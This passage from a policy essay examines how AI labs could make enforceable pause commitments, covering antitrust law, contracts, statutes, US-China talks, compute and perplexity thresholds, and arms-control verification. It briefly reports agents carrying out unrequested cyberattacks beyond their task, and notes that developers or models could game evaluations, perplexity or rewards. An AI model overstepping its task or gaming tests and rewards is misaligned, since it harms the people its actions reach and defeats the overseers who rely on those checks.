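| Separate pledges | Rarely a rival. A regulator may, if the pledge misled customers | A new owner, only if it repeats the pledge | Any company, at any time |
| Contract between companies | The other companies, if the contract is lawful | The merged company. A buyer of assets usually owes nothing unless it takes the contract on | A company that uses an exit clause, or breaks the contract and pays damages |
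| Separate contracts with a common auditor | The auditor. Rivals only if the contracts give them that right | As for a contract between companies | Each company, by ending its own contract |
| Statute | The agency in charge. Others only if the statute allows it | Every company it covers, until the legislature repeals it | No company, short of leaving the jurisdiction |
| Treaty | Other states, before a court or arbitrator that both have accepted | The state, whichever government is in power | A state that uses the withdrawal clause |

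Even a pledge can have legal consequences. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, might act against a company that advertised its use of outside evaluators and then denied them access. But a rival that slowed its own development because it relied on the pledge would normally get no compensation.

A contract gives a rival a claim against the developer that signed it, but the contract is weakest when ownership changes. When two companies merge, the surviving company generally inherits the contract. However, a developer could sell its chips, model and research team to a new company that never signed. The contract should therefore forbid any transfer of the assets it covers unless the buyer first accepts the same duties.

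When rival developers use a common auditor, a company injured by another's breach may have nobody to sue. Suppose Google and OpenAI each sign a contract with the same auditor, and OpenAI breaks its terms. Google has no contract with OpenAI. The auditor does, but it has lost little. The contracts could give each developer a right to enforce the others' promises, but the arrangement would then be much closer to a contract between rivals, with the legal risks that brings.

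Only a statute binds companies that never agreed, including ones founded after it passes. It also survives a change of government better than the Accord. A new president could ignore the Accord on the first day in office, but repealing a statute takes an act of Congress. Until then, an unsympathetic administration can still enforce the statute weakly. A treaty outlasts the government that signed it, but it places duties on states, which then have to impose them on their own companies.

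### Why a pause looks like a cartel

A joint pause is an agreement to stop competing for a while, and US antitrust law exists to keep competitors competing. Section 1 of the Sherman Act outlaws every "contract, combination ..., or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits for competition against the harm. They treat a few kinds as illegal per se, which means they don't consider any justification. Agreements to fix prices, divide markets or limit output usually fall into this group. Developers that agreed to stop training and releasing models could easily look like producers limiting their output.

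Even if a court applied the rule of reason, safety might not count as a benefit. The leading case is *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), in which an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to poor engineering and endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". It reasoned that Congress had decided that competition serves the public, so an industry could not defend a restraint by arguing that competition itself was dangerous.

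Felstead thinks a court might treat AI differently because the risks are catastrophic and fall mostly on people who are not party to any transaction. The second reason is weaker, since a collapsing bridge also kills people who never hired the engineer. The scale of the possible harm is a better argument, and so is the narrower scope of the restraint. The engineers banned bidding on every project, while a pause could apply only from when a model fails a test until the developer fixes the problem.

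A second argument comes from *NCAA v. Board of Regents*, a college sports case in which the Court declined to apply the per se rule because a league cannot offer games unless rival teams agree on some rules. AI developers would have trouble claiming the same, because they already sell models without any agreement to pause. They would have to argue that a pause would let them offer something no developer could offer alone, such as a credible assurance that rivals are not skimping on safety.

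Plaintiffs under Section 1 must first prove that an agreement exists, and courts have refused to infer one merely because competitors behave alike. Felstead points out that the features that make a pause work also give plaintiffs that proof. A written commitment, a duty to notify the others, inspections and a penalty for defecting all show that the companies agreed and on what terms.

Illegality would also weaken the bond. Courts generally refuse to enforce a contract that violates antitrust law, so a developer that broke the pause could try to recover its forfeited money by arguing that the whole agreement was void. In the earlier example, a developer gained 2 by racing while its rival paused, and a bond of 3 deterred it. If the forfeit survives a legal challenge only with probability q, the expected loss falls from 3 to 3q, and the bond deters cheating only when q is above two thirds.

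Keeping a promise vague does not guarantee protection from antitrust suits either. On September 18, 2026, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that they had agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. The complaint rests almost entirely on public statements, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026). The plaintiffs treat Amodei's September essay as an offer and OpenAI's response as acceptance. Amodei had written that certain safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Two days later Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company did not intend to wait for one, and the next day its policy chief confirmed that it had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs cite the request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew the risk.

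These are allegations. Several executives express a shared concern in public, which is not yet an agreement to slow down, and developers can work together on safety without one. But the plaintiffs don't claim that the safety concerns are fake, and under *Professional Engineers* they may not have to. The defendants could face the legal consequences of an agreement without getting its benefits, since no developer could enforce those public statements against another.

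### Coordinated pausing in four versions

The most developed proposal for a joint pause shows how far the risk depends on form. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett published it in 2023 as *Coordinated pausing*, and Felstead goes through it step by step:

1. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training and fine-tuning it, stops developing and deploying similar models, and withholds related research.
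3. Other developers learn of the failure and pause their own work on similar models.
4. During the pause, the dangerous capability is studied and safety precautions put in place.
5. Work resumes once the models meet agreed safety thresholds.

A developer whose model fails under this scheme doesn't fall far behind its rivals, because they stop too. Admitting a failure therefore hurts it less than if it had to pause alone. But the rivals have to stop because of a problem in somebody else's model, so they have a reason to contest the result or insist that their own models aren't similar. The parties would need to define "similar" before signing.

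Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of pausing, which match the four legal forms. In voluntary pausing, developers promise nothing and pause in response to public pressure. Felstead sees little antitrust risk in this because there is no agreement, but it gives developers little reason to expect the others to stop.

Under a pausing agreement, the developers sign one contract committing them to hire an outside evaluator, notify each other of failures, and pause when a model fails. The legal risk is considerable because the companies would be agreeing directly to develop and supply less, which a court could find illegal per se.

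The mutual-auditor version replaces this with separate contracts. Each developer promises the same auditor that it will pause if its own model fails or if the auditor reports that another developer's model has failed. Felstead considers this easier to defend, particularly if the auditor is independent and the tests leave it no discretion. But one developer's failure would still reduce another's output, and using separate contracts does not rule out a finding of conspiracy. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), the Supreme Court inferred a conspiracy among film distributors that had each accepted the same terms from a cinema chain, knowing that the chain had asked the others too.

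If a law requires the pause, the antitrust risk largely disappears, because companies that obey a legal mandate are not conspiring. Such a law also binds everybody, but the developers cannot pass it by themselves.

### Proposed ways around the problem

Much safety cooperation probably needs no special protection from antitrust law. Felstead thinks testing each other's models, sharing incident reports and jointly building models for safety research are unlikely to raise serious antitrust concerns. OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own evaluations on each other's public models in 2025. The lawyer Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing avenues leave developers more room for collective safety work than the debate over waivers suggests. It is least clear whether the pause itself would be lawful, and the remedies differ in how much of the pause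 they would cover.

The quickest way to get antitrust guidance is a business review letter, in which the Department of Justice tells companies how it may respond to a proposed arrangement. The department and the FTC could also issue new guidelines. Their 2000 guidelines presumed some collaborations lawful, for example where the partners held no more than 20% of a market, or where at least three other independent research efforts could substitute for theirs. A pact that included all the leading developers would probably fail both tests, so new guidelines would need a category for AI safety.

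Guidance is also a weak basis for a promise meant to last years. The agencies withdrew the 2000 guidelines in December 2024, and in 2026 they opened an inquiry into what should replace them. Guidance does not bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs, who can collect three times their losses, so the developers would owe $3 billion if a court found that a pause had cost customers $1 billion.

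The National Cooperative Research and Production Act offers firmer protection. Under the Act, courts must judge research joint ventures by the rule of reason, and ventures that notify the government can limit damages to the actual loss, which would be $1 billion in this example. But the Act excludes agreements that restrict the marketing or distribution of a product, so it may not cover a pause. Felstead suggests an exception for pauses that respond to narrowly defined safety triggers and follow a transparent, time-limited and reviewable process.

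Another model is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which lets companies exchange information about cyber threats without antitrust liability. The Law Reform Institute has drafted a similar exemption for exchanging information or assistance to prevent, investigate or mitigate a "frontier model risk". It would protect a developer that warned its rivals about a dangerous capability. It is much less clear whether an agreement to stop work counts as "assistance", so a drafter should not rely on the exemption to cover one.

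US states may offer another route. *Any State Can Make AI Safety Cooperation Legal* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) argues that a state government can let AI companies coordinate on safety without breaching federal antitrust law. Under the established state-action doctrine, a state can shield private companies from that law if it clearly authorizes their conduct and actively supervises it. Supervision is the harder condition to meet, because a state that simply approved a pact and left the companies to run it would give them little protection. The state would need officials who could review each decision to pause or resume.

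### Objections to companies setting their own pace

Some critics doubt the companies' motives. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that FTC chair Andrew Ferguson questioned the sincerity of companies that ask for safety regulation while also seeking antitrust exemptions. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the companies approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. A "moat" is whatever protects an established company from competitors. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

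The suspicion is reasonable because a pause among the leading companies could save each of them a great deal of money on training while they kept selling their existing models, perhaps at higher prices. The companies might sincerely fear an accident and still benefit from reduced competition.

Amodei replies, in part, that companies should not set the pace alone. He proposes that governments require embedded evaluators at every frontier developer, and he wants legislation as well as voluntary steps. In September he asked for a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations, which is hard to reconcile with the broad exemption that Law360 describes. Felstead favors legal protection for coordinated pauses but opposes a general antitrust exemption for AI companies.

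The terms of a pact can distinguish a safety agreement from a cartel better than arguments about motive can. Companies running a cartel would want control over prices, customers and new entrants. A safety agreement can leave all of these alone and tie each pause to a public test. It can also expire unless somebody outside the industry renews it, and let the antitrust agencies ask a court to stop any abuse, a power the Law Reform Institute's draft preserves. If developers refused such terms, Ferguson's doubts would look much stronger.

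Other critics think the companies would stop too late or too little. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, quoted by Duball, argues that only legal liability, regulation and a fundamental change in the race can reduce the harm. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects to Amodei's idea of a "race to the top", in which a leading developer sets an example that others feel pressure to match. Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic's standards are still far too low and that being in the lead speeds up its rivals. Amodei concedes that being ahead accelerates the field, but defends the strategy by pointing to Anthropic's record.

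The two sides disagree less about liability than they seem to. Amodei wrote in November that complying with AI legislation should not protect a company from being sued for harm, and that states should be free to go further than federal law in most areas. Mowshowitz agrees with both points and accepts that liability alone is not enough. A commitment should likewise allow a developer that passes its audit to be held liable to the people it injures.

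Both the critics and Amodei would therefore accept a larger role for law, which leaves the question of what to do until a law passes. Trump opposes federal legislation, and Duball describes an impasse in Congress. Refusing all private coordination until then would preserve competition but also leave in place the race that Pascal wants to change.

### What the United States and China have agreed

An American statute would not bind Chinese developers, so a lasting limit also needs an agreement between states. The two governments took a small step toward one during President Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States on September 23–25, 2026. *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that they will hold a regular AI Dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due in November, and set up a channel for communicating about AI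 incidents. The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026).

As a contract, this has parties and a subject but imposes very few obligations. The item Xinhua published does not define an incident, set a deadline for reporting one, or require either side to report at all. It also does not limit anyone's AI development.

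The channel could still prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. Amodei describes a 2026 incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out unrequested cyberattacks on targets unrelated to their task. If a swarm like that attacked Chinese systems, officials in Beijing might mistake it for a deliberate American operation. A quick explanation would help only if they believed it, so the channel would be more useful if the two sides agreed beforehand what evidence to send, such as logs showing where the agents ran and when the developer shut them down.

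People disagree about whether rivals that distrust each other can go further. Amodei wants to coordinate with authoritarian governments "to the extent this is possible", but he stresses that compliance would be hard to verify and would keep export controls in place. He also insists that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. A government that shares this view is unlikely to accept a promise it cannot check.

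The opposing argument is that a pact does not need trust if each side can detect cheating in time to respond. Anthropic makes this assumption in its conditions for a pause, which require developers in several countries to verify that the others have stopped. In the repeated game described earlier, a pact without trust is possible only if inspections are fast enough and the victim can still retaliate when it discovers the cheating.

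Even perfect inspections would not settle what each side gets from an agreement. Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions, and that it has other ways to slow China down. For China, these are reasons to refuse a pause, which would keep it behind while export controls continued to widen the gap. An agreement may have to offer the lagging side something in return, such as access to safety research or a gradual easing of some export controls, and those concessions would need their own verification and stakes.

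The legal form also determines how much of the commitment survives an election. A state visit produces political understandings, which a later president can drop without breaching a treaty. A treaty is harder to abandon but slower to conclude, and in the United States it needs the consent of two thirds of the Senate. The two governments could begin with matching domestic laws, each taking effect only when the other does. That would avoid a ratification vote, give each state legal power over its own developers, and solve the problem of who moves first. Without waiting for either government, companies can already hire a common auditor, give it access and agree on tests, while leaving the duty to pause to legislation, which can lawfully impose it.

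## Writing a promise that can be measured

Nobody could enforce a bare promise not to build dangerous AI, because each side would decide for itself what counts as dangerous. Calls to "pace" AI development have the same weakness. Leicht (2026) complains in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that no one knows what pacing means or how to implement it. A drafter has to turn the aim into a measurable quantity, a threshold on that quantity, and a trigger.

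For a cap on training, the quantity might be the number of operations in a training run and the threshold 10²⁴ FLOP. If the trigger is the end of a run that exceeds this threshold, the developer will already have the model that its rivals wanted to prevent. A safer trigger is the start of any run that would exceed the threshold.

Drafters have five main quantities to choose from.

| Quantity | What it measures | How a party could game it | Why it goes stale |
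|---|---|---|---|
| Chips held | Capacity to train or run models | Hide chips, or spread them among owners and sites | Newer chips do more work, and better methods need fewer of them |
| Training compute | The work that goes into one model | Split a run, or leave some stages out of the count | Better methods get more ability from the same compute |
| Evaluation results | What a model can do on chosen tasks | Train on the test, or test half-heartedly | Models reach the top score, and new tools bring out abilities the test missed |
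| Perplexity | How well a model predicts text before later training | Spoil the score without spoiling the model | Later training adds ability and leaves the score alone |
| Breakout time | How long a cheat would need to reach the danger | Argue for convenient assumptions, or hide research | Any advance in chips, methods or permitted models shortens it |

Inspectors can count chips and measure compute before a dangerous model exists. Evaluation results and perplexity are more closely related to the capabilities people fear, but no one can measure them until the model has been trained.

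### Limits on compute and chips

One detailed draft of a compute limit comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit whose researchers think AI developers are not on track to make superintelligence safe. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt progress toward superintelligence, possibly for decades. The coalition would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need its approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither.

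The ban is deliberately strict because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, and Scher and colleagues think setting the limit too high would do far more harm than setting it too low. Some capable models of 2025 were only slightly above the limit. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴. People could keep using existing models but could not train new ones at that scale. Training methods would also improve between drafting and signing, so a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP when the agreement took effect would be more capable than a 2025 model trained with the same amount.

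A looser cap might stop nothing. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, disclosed that most of that year's Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, had each used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The bettors who chose 10³⁰ FLOP as a milestone in 2022 set it at least 10,000 times too high.

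A compute cap also needs a definition of one training run. A developer could train a model with 9 × 10²³ FLOP, stop, and continue training the same model under a new name. It could also use most of its compute to generate training data and count only the final stage. The definition should therefore include all the compute used to train the model and its predecessors, and to generate training data for it with other models.

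The draft supports its compute limits with a limit on chips. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a standard Nvidia AI chip, together outside monitored facilities. Sixteen cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, 16 chips would take about a week to reach the monitoring threshold of 10²² FLOP and about two years to reach the ban at 10²⁴. Someone with 16 unmonitored chips could therefore cross the threshold easily but would struggle to break the ban. A chip limit alone would be less precise, because the same chips can run an old model for customers or train a new one.

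### Evaluations and if-then commitments

Compute is only a rough guide to danger, so many developers have tied their promises to what a model can do. In a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, Holden Karnofsky called these if-then commitments: if a model has a certain capability, certain safeguards must be in place, and the developer will delay deployment or development until they are.

His main example concerns chemical and biological weapons. The "tripwire" is a model that can coach a malicious user well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. A developer whose model has this ability may deploy it only where determined users reliably fail to get such help, and must store it where terrorists are very unlikely to steal it. If the developer can't do both, it should not keep the model. People who disagree about when the danger will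 arrive can still support this commitment, because those who expect it soon would get safeguards soon and those who doubt it expect to do little more than testing.

No one can responsibly run the direct test, which would be to give novices a model and see whether they could make the weapon. Evaluators could instead set laboratory tasks that use a harmless substitute, or ask the model questions that novices had put to a human expert. The simplest test is a quiz on chemistry and biology. All of these are easier than the real task, so if a model fails them, that is good evidence that it is safe, but passing doesn't show that it is dangerous. Karnofsky suggests adding a buffer by requiring the safeguards once tests show that the tripwire is near.

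The buffer also allows for abilities that the tests missed. A model that fails a test may pass it with better prompts, further training or more tools. A developer that wanted a low score could put little effort into testing, so the contract should specify who runs the test and how much effort they must make.

By mid-2024, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had published frameworks of this kind, and 16 companies had said they would have one by early 2025. OpenAI's framework barred further development of a model at a "critical" level of risk. Anthropic promised to pause as needed to keep its safeguards ahead of its models, while Google would choose safeguards case by case.

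Since then, the safeguards have lasted better than the promises to pause. In May 2025, Anthropic applied its stricter protections to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had reached the relevant threshold, which is how a buffer should work. But a month earlier, OpenAI had revised its framework to let it relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause even if its rivals did not. Both changes fit the prisoner's dilemma, in which a developer that pauses alone gets the worst payoff. An agreement that applied the same tripwire to every developer would remove that excuse for weakening a commitment.

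Tests also become less useful as models approach the maximum achievable score. When researchers published MMLU in 2020, the best model scored 43.9%, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. By 2025, GPT-4.1 scored 90.2%. The practical ceiling is about 93% because around 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so no model could legitimately have met a threshold of 95%, however capable it was.

Even on a measure with no maximum score, models can reach a threshold sooner than its drafters expect. METR, which evaluates AI models, estimates the length of task a model can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on METR's early 2026 update, reports that this length was doubling about every 3.5 months, compared with an older estimate of seven. If parties set their limit at four times the current length, models would reach it in 14 months at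 the old rate and seven at the new one. An agreement should therefore define the dangerous ability in words and let a neutral evaluator replace the tests as they become outdated.

### Perplexity

In November 2026, OpenAI proposed limits based on perplexity, which measures how well a language model predicts the next token (a word or fragment of a word) after pretraining alone. Pretraining is the first of two main training stages, in which the model learns to make these predictions from a huge body of text. The second stage, reinforcement learning, rewards it for good answers and completed tasks.

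Suppose a test text has three tokens, and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Multiplied together, these make 1/64, and the cube root of that is 1/4. Perplexity is the inverse, 4, so the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. A model that gave each correct token a probability of 1/2 would score 2, and lower is better. For N tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_N, the formula is

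perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N).

Researchers usually report its natural logarithm, called the loss, which is 1.39 for a perplexity of 4 and 0.69 for a perplexity of 2.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki argues that most AI techniques only harness intelligence that comes from training a good predictor, so the quality of prediction is the thing to track. Pachocki published the company's own scores on code kept out of training, where GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91 (overfeed.news, *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post*, 2026). At about 0.76, a model began producing groundbreaking mathematics, and Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70. Developers would agree not to cross limits based on perplexity and other measurements until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached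 a concrete milestone.

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, supported limits on AI capability on November 30. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they called perplexity the company's "closest approximation of model IQ". The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved, but a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman argue that shared rules would keep cautious companies from falling behind. Their proposal has a quantity to measure but does not yet include a first limit, a body to check it or a penalty for crossing it.

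Perplexity has the advantage of having no fixed set of questions for models to exhaust, and Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that it has held up as a measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete. But the parties would have to agree quickly. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterward. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the earlier rate, but takes less than five months at the later one.

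### Kaplan's objections to a perplexity limit

Anthropic's chief science officer replied on December 4. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes OpenAI's data and publishes Anthropic's own loss curve, but finds three drawbacks in using loss as a limit. The clearest is that loss ignores reinforcement learning. The Japanese site oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models, which Anthropic scored on its internal capability index:

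| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have let OpenAI build o3 but forbidden GPT-4.5, which was less capable. Anthropic's index draws mostly on private tests, so outsiders can't fully check these scores, but OpenAI's curve supports the same conclusion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, finds little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. A perplexity limit set just below GPT-4's would have allowed nearly all of OpenAI's progress between the two models.

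Kaplan also warns that developers could shift the number through their choice of training setup or test format. Scores can also differ for innocent reasons. O'Shei (2026), in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate*, points out that the score depends on the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. If a sentence has a total loss of 12, a tokenizer that cuts it into 12 tokens gives a loss of 1.0 per token, and one that cuts it into 15 gives 0.8. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead would remove this difference. Using the same test text would also help, because each company now measures loss on its own private code, and only the slopes of their curves are comparable.

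Deliberate gaming is harder to rule out. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes a hypothetical capable model that never writes the letter Z. It gives every token containing a Z a probability of zero, so its perplexity is infinite. Even one very bad guess can greatly raise perplexity on a short text. If the model in the earlier example gave its third token a probability of one in a million instead of 1/8, its perplexity would rise from 4 to 200. Auditors would notice anything so crude by reading the training code and data, and could briefly retrain the model to uncover hidden ability. It is less clear what they should decide when a developer has changed its tokenizer or training objective for reasons that might be legitimate.

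Kaplan's remaining objection is that a limit on pretraining would push developers toward more reinforcement learning. *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (The Rupture Brief, 2026) quotes him as saying that this is possibly "a more dangerous path". A model trained for rewards may learn to earn them in ways its developer did not intend.

How much a perplexity limit would slow progress is uncertain. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov studied 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Among models with equal perplexity, scores on a public capability index rose 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best open-weight models overall. If leading companies' models behave the same way, a perplexity limit would at most halve the speed of progress. This estimate may not hold once developers put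 all their effort into later training.

Larsen and colleagues would still welcome a limit if a reasonable third party judged compliance. They worry more about what they call overhang. Developers would keep discovering better pretraining methods that they could not use, and whoever broke the limit could apply them all at once. In the repeated game, the temptation to defect would grow each year the agreement lasted, so the stake would have to grow too.

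Kaplan prefers combining several measures, including overall ability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. This would close some loopholes, but as with the seven-event wager, each added trigger raises the chance that one goes off by mistake. Perplexity would probably work best as a warning that brings in evaluators, with the duty to stop depending on what they find.

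### Breakout time

Breakout time is how long a party would need, after breaking its promise, to reach the outcome the promise is meant to prevent. The 2015 nuclear deal aimed to keep Iran at least a year away from having enough material for a bomb.

For AI, suppose a dangerous model would take 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and a cheat could hide enough chips to supply 10²⁵ FLOP a month. The cheat's breakout time is then ten months. If inspectors visit every three months, the resolution authority takes two months to rule, and the other parties need three more to respond, the whole process takes eight months and leaves two to spare. If training methods then become three times more efficient, the cheat needs only 3.3 months and may finish before anyone has ruled on the breach.

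Unlike the other four quantities, breakout time connects the limit to what the other parties can do about a breach. But it can only be estimated, and the estimate depends on hidden chips, unpublished research and a guess about where the danger begins. Capable models also help to build their successors, so each advance that an agreement permits can shorten breakout time. It is therefore a poor trigger for a penalty. It is most useful in negotiation, where the parties can choose a breakout time and work backward to limits on chips and compute that inspectors can check. In the example, restoring the ten months would require a two-thirds cut in the compute a cheat could hide.

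### How a fixed cap decays

Suppose algorithms become three times more efficient each year. After three years, a developer can do with 10²⁴ FLOP what once took 3³ × 10²⁴, or 2.7 × 10²⁵. An unchanged compute limit would then allow the parties to build models they originally agreed to ban.

A common estimate is that language models become about three times more compute-efficient each year. In 2024, Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, a gain of 2.8 times a year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3. The research group Epoch AI has since developed another method, which compares models' scores with their training compute to separate the gains due to better software from those due to more compute. The current rate may well be above three. Mowshowitz quotes a METR researcher who thinks that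 more efficient use of compute accounts for much of the recent acceleration, and McCandlish's disclosure about Claude is consistent with that view.

An indexed cap falls as efficiency rises. If the original cap is C and efficiency grows by a factor of g each year, the cap after t years is C/gᵗ.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | What 10²⁴ FLOP is worth after three years, at the original efficiency | Indexed cap after three years |
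|---|---|---|
| 1.8 times | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 1.7 × 10²³ |
| 3 times | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 3.7 × 10²² |
| 5.3 times | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | 6.7 × 10²¹ |

At the fastest rate, the ban threshold drops below the draft agreement's monitoring threshold of 10²², so the monitoring threshold and the limit on unmonitored chips would also have to fall. Sixteen unmonitored H100s would have needed two years to exceed the original ban threshold, but they would exceed a cap of 3.7 × 10²² in less than a month. Keeping the two-year margin would mean allowing less than one unmonitored chip, and the agreement would soon apply to chips in universities and homes.

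Indexing can therefore add some years, but probably not decades. This is a strong reason for the draft's restrictions on research into better algorithms, which are meant to lower g itself. Scher and colleagues want those restrictions to be as narrow as possible. Their draft also lets the parties change the thresholds after the agreement takes effect. A small council, at first only the United States and China, would govern the agreement, because fewer parties can agree on changes faster.

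The parties would then argue over g. The most efficient methods are trade secrets, so a developer knows its own progress better than any neutral body can, and it gains if the official figure is too low. The parties may also progress at different rates. Suppose one side's methods improve threefold each year and the other's twofold. If the cap follows the faster side, then after three years the slower side can build only 8/27, or about 30%, of what it could at the start. If the cap follows the slower side, the faster one can build 27/8, or about 3.4 times, what it could at the start. Either choice shifts power between them, so they will argue over g even if both are honest.

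The parties could measure g through a public yearly contest to train a small model to a fixed loss using as little compute as possible. Programmers already hold similar contests for speed. Neither side could hide the result, but methods that work on small models may not work on large ones, and developers could hold back their best ideas.

A simpler agreement could lower the cap by two thirds each year unless the parties vote to change it. If they deadlocked, the cap would keep falling, whereas a fixed cap would constrain them less as their methods improved. The side whose methods improve more slowly would have the most reason to object, and might demand a slower decline or access to some of its rival's safety research before signing.

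## How arms control treaties check compliance

Any cap on compute, fixed or falling, needs some way for each side to find out whether the other is observing it. States have faced the same problem with missiles, nuclear material and chemical weapons for more than 50 years, and most of their solutions combine the same few steps:

1. Declaration. Each state lists its weapons and the sites that hold them, and keeps the list up to date.
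2. Baseline count. Inspectors visit the listed sites soon after the treaty takes effect and check the starting numbers.
3. Routine inspection. Inspectors return at short notice to sites of their choosing, often up to a yearly quota.
4. Challenge inspection. A state that suspects cheating demands a visit to a particular place, whether or not it is on the list.
5. National intelligence. Each state keeps watch throughout with its own satellites, sensors and spies.
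6. A forum for complaints. The parties meet in a standing commission to raise suspicions and settle practical disputes.

The declaration makes the other steps manageable because a single missile found outside the declared locations is a breach. Without it, inspectors would have to count every missile in a country to show that there were too many.

Few treaties contain all six steps. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) notes that the earliest US–Soviet limits relied on national intelligence alone, because the Soviet Union feared that inspectors would spy. Later treaties added inspections, but only of declared sites, so states still relied on satellites and other intelligence to find secret ones.

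### The INF Treaty

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers. According to Atomic Archive's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*, the United States eliminated 846 missiles and the Soviet Union eliminated 1,846. Each country's inspectors watched the other eliminate its missiles.

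It was harder to show that nobody was building new ones. A Soviet plant at Votkinsk assembled the SS-25, a permitted missile that resembled the banned SS-20 and traveled in a similar canister and railcar. *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), describes how the negotiators dealt with this. Up to 30 American inspectors could live beside the plant and watch its gates around the clock for as long as 13 years, but they could not go inside. They weighed, measured and scanned any departing railcar large enough to hold a banned missile. The SS-20's second stage was 2.87 meters long and the SS-25's was 3.07, so inspectors could tell them apart from a scan. Eight times a year, they could also pick a canister and have the Soviets open it. Soviet inspectors kept a similar watch on a former rocket motor plant in Magna, Utah, mainly for reciprocity.

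All inspections under the INF Treaty ended on June 1, 2001, although the treaty's missile ban continued, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* cites US intelligence findings that Russia had probably begun secretly developing a banned cruise missile, the 9M729, by the mid-2000s. Russia first tested the missile from a fixed launcher to well over 500 kilometers, which the treaty allowed for missiles intended for ships or aircraft. It then tested the same missile from a mobile launcher to less than 500 kilometers. Each test could appear lawful on its own, but together they gave Russia a mobile missile of banned range. Russia denied that the missile could fly that far.

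Even if the inspections had continued, they could easily have missed a secret program elsewhere, because inspectors had been confined to declared sites and one factory's gates. American intelligence noticed suspicious activity, reportedly by 2008. The United States made its accusation public in 2014, and the treaty's complaints forum, the Special Verification Commission, met about it in 2016 and 2017 without result. The commission had worked through many practical disputes over the factory monitoring in the treaty's early years, but it had no way to settle an accusation that Russia denied. The United States left the treaty in August 2019, about 11 years after the first suspicions.

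### New START

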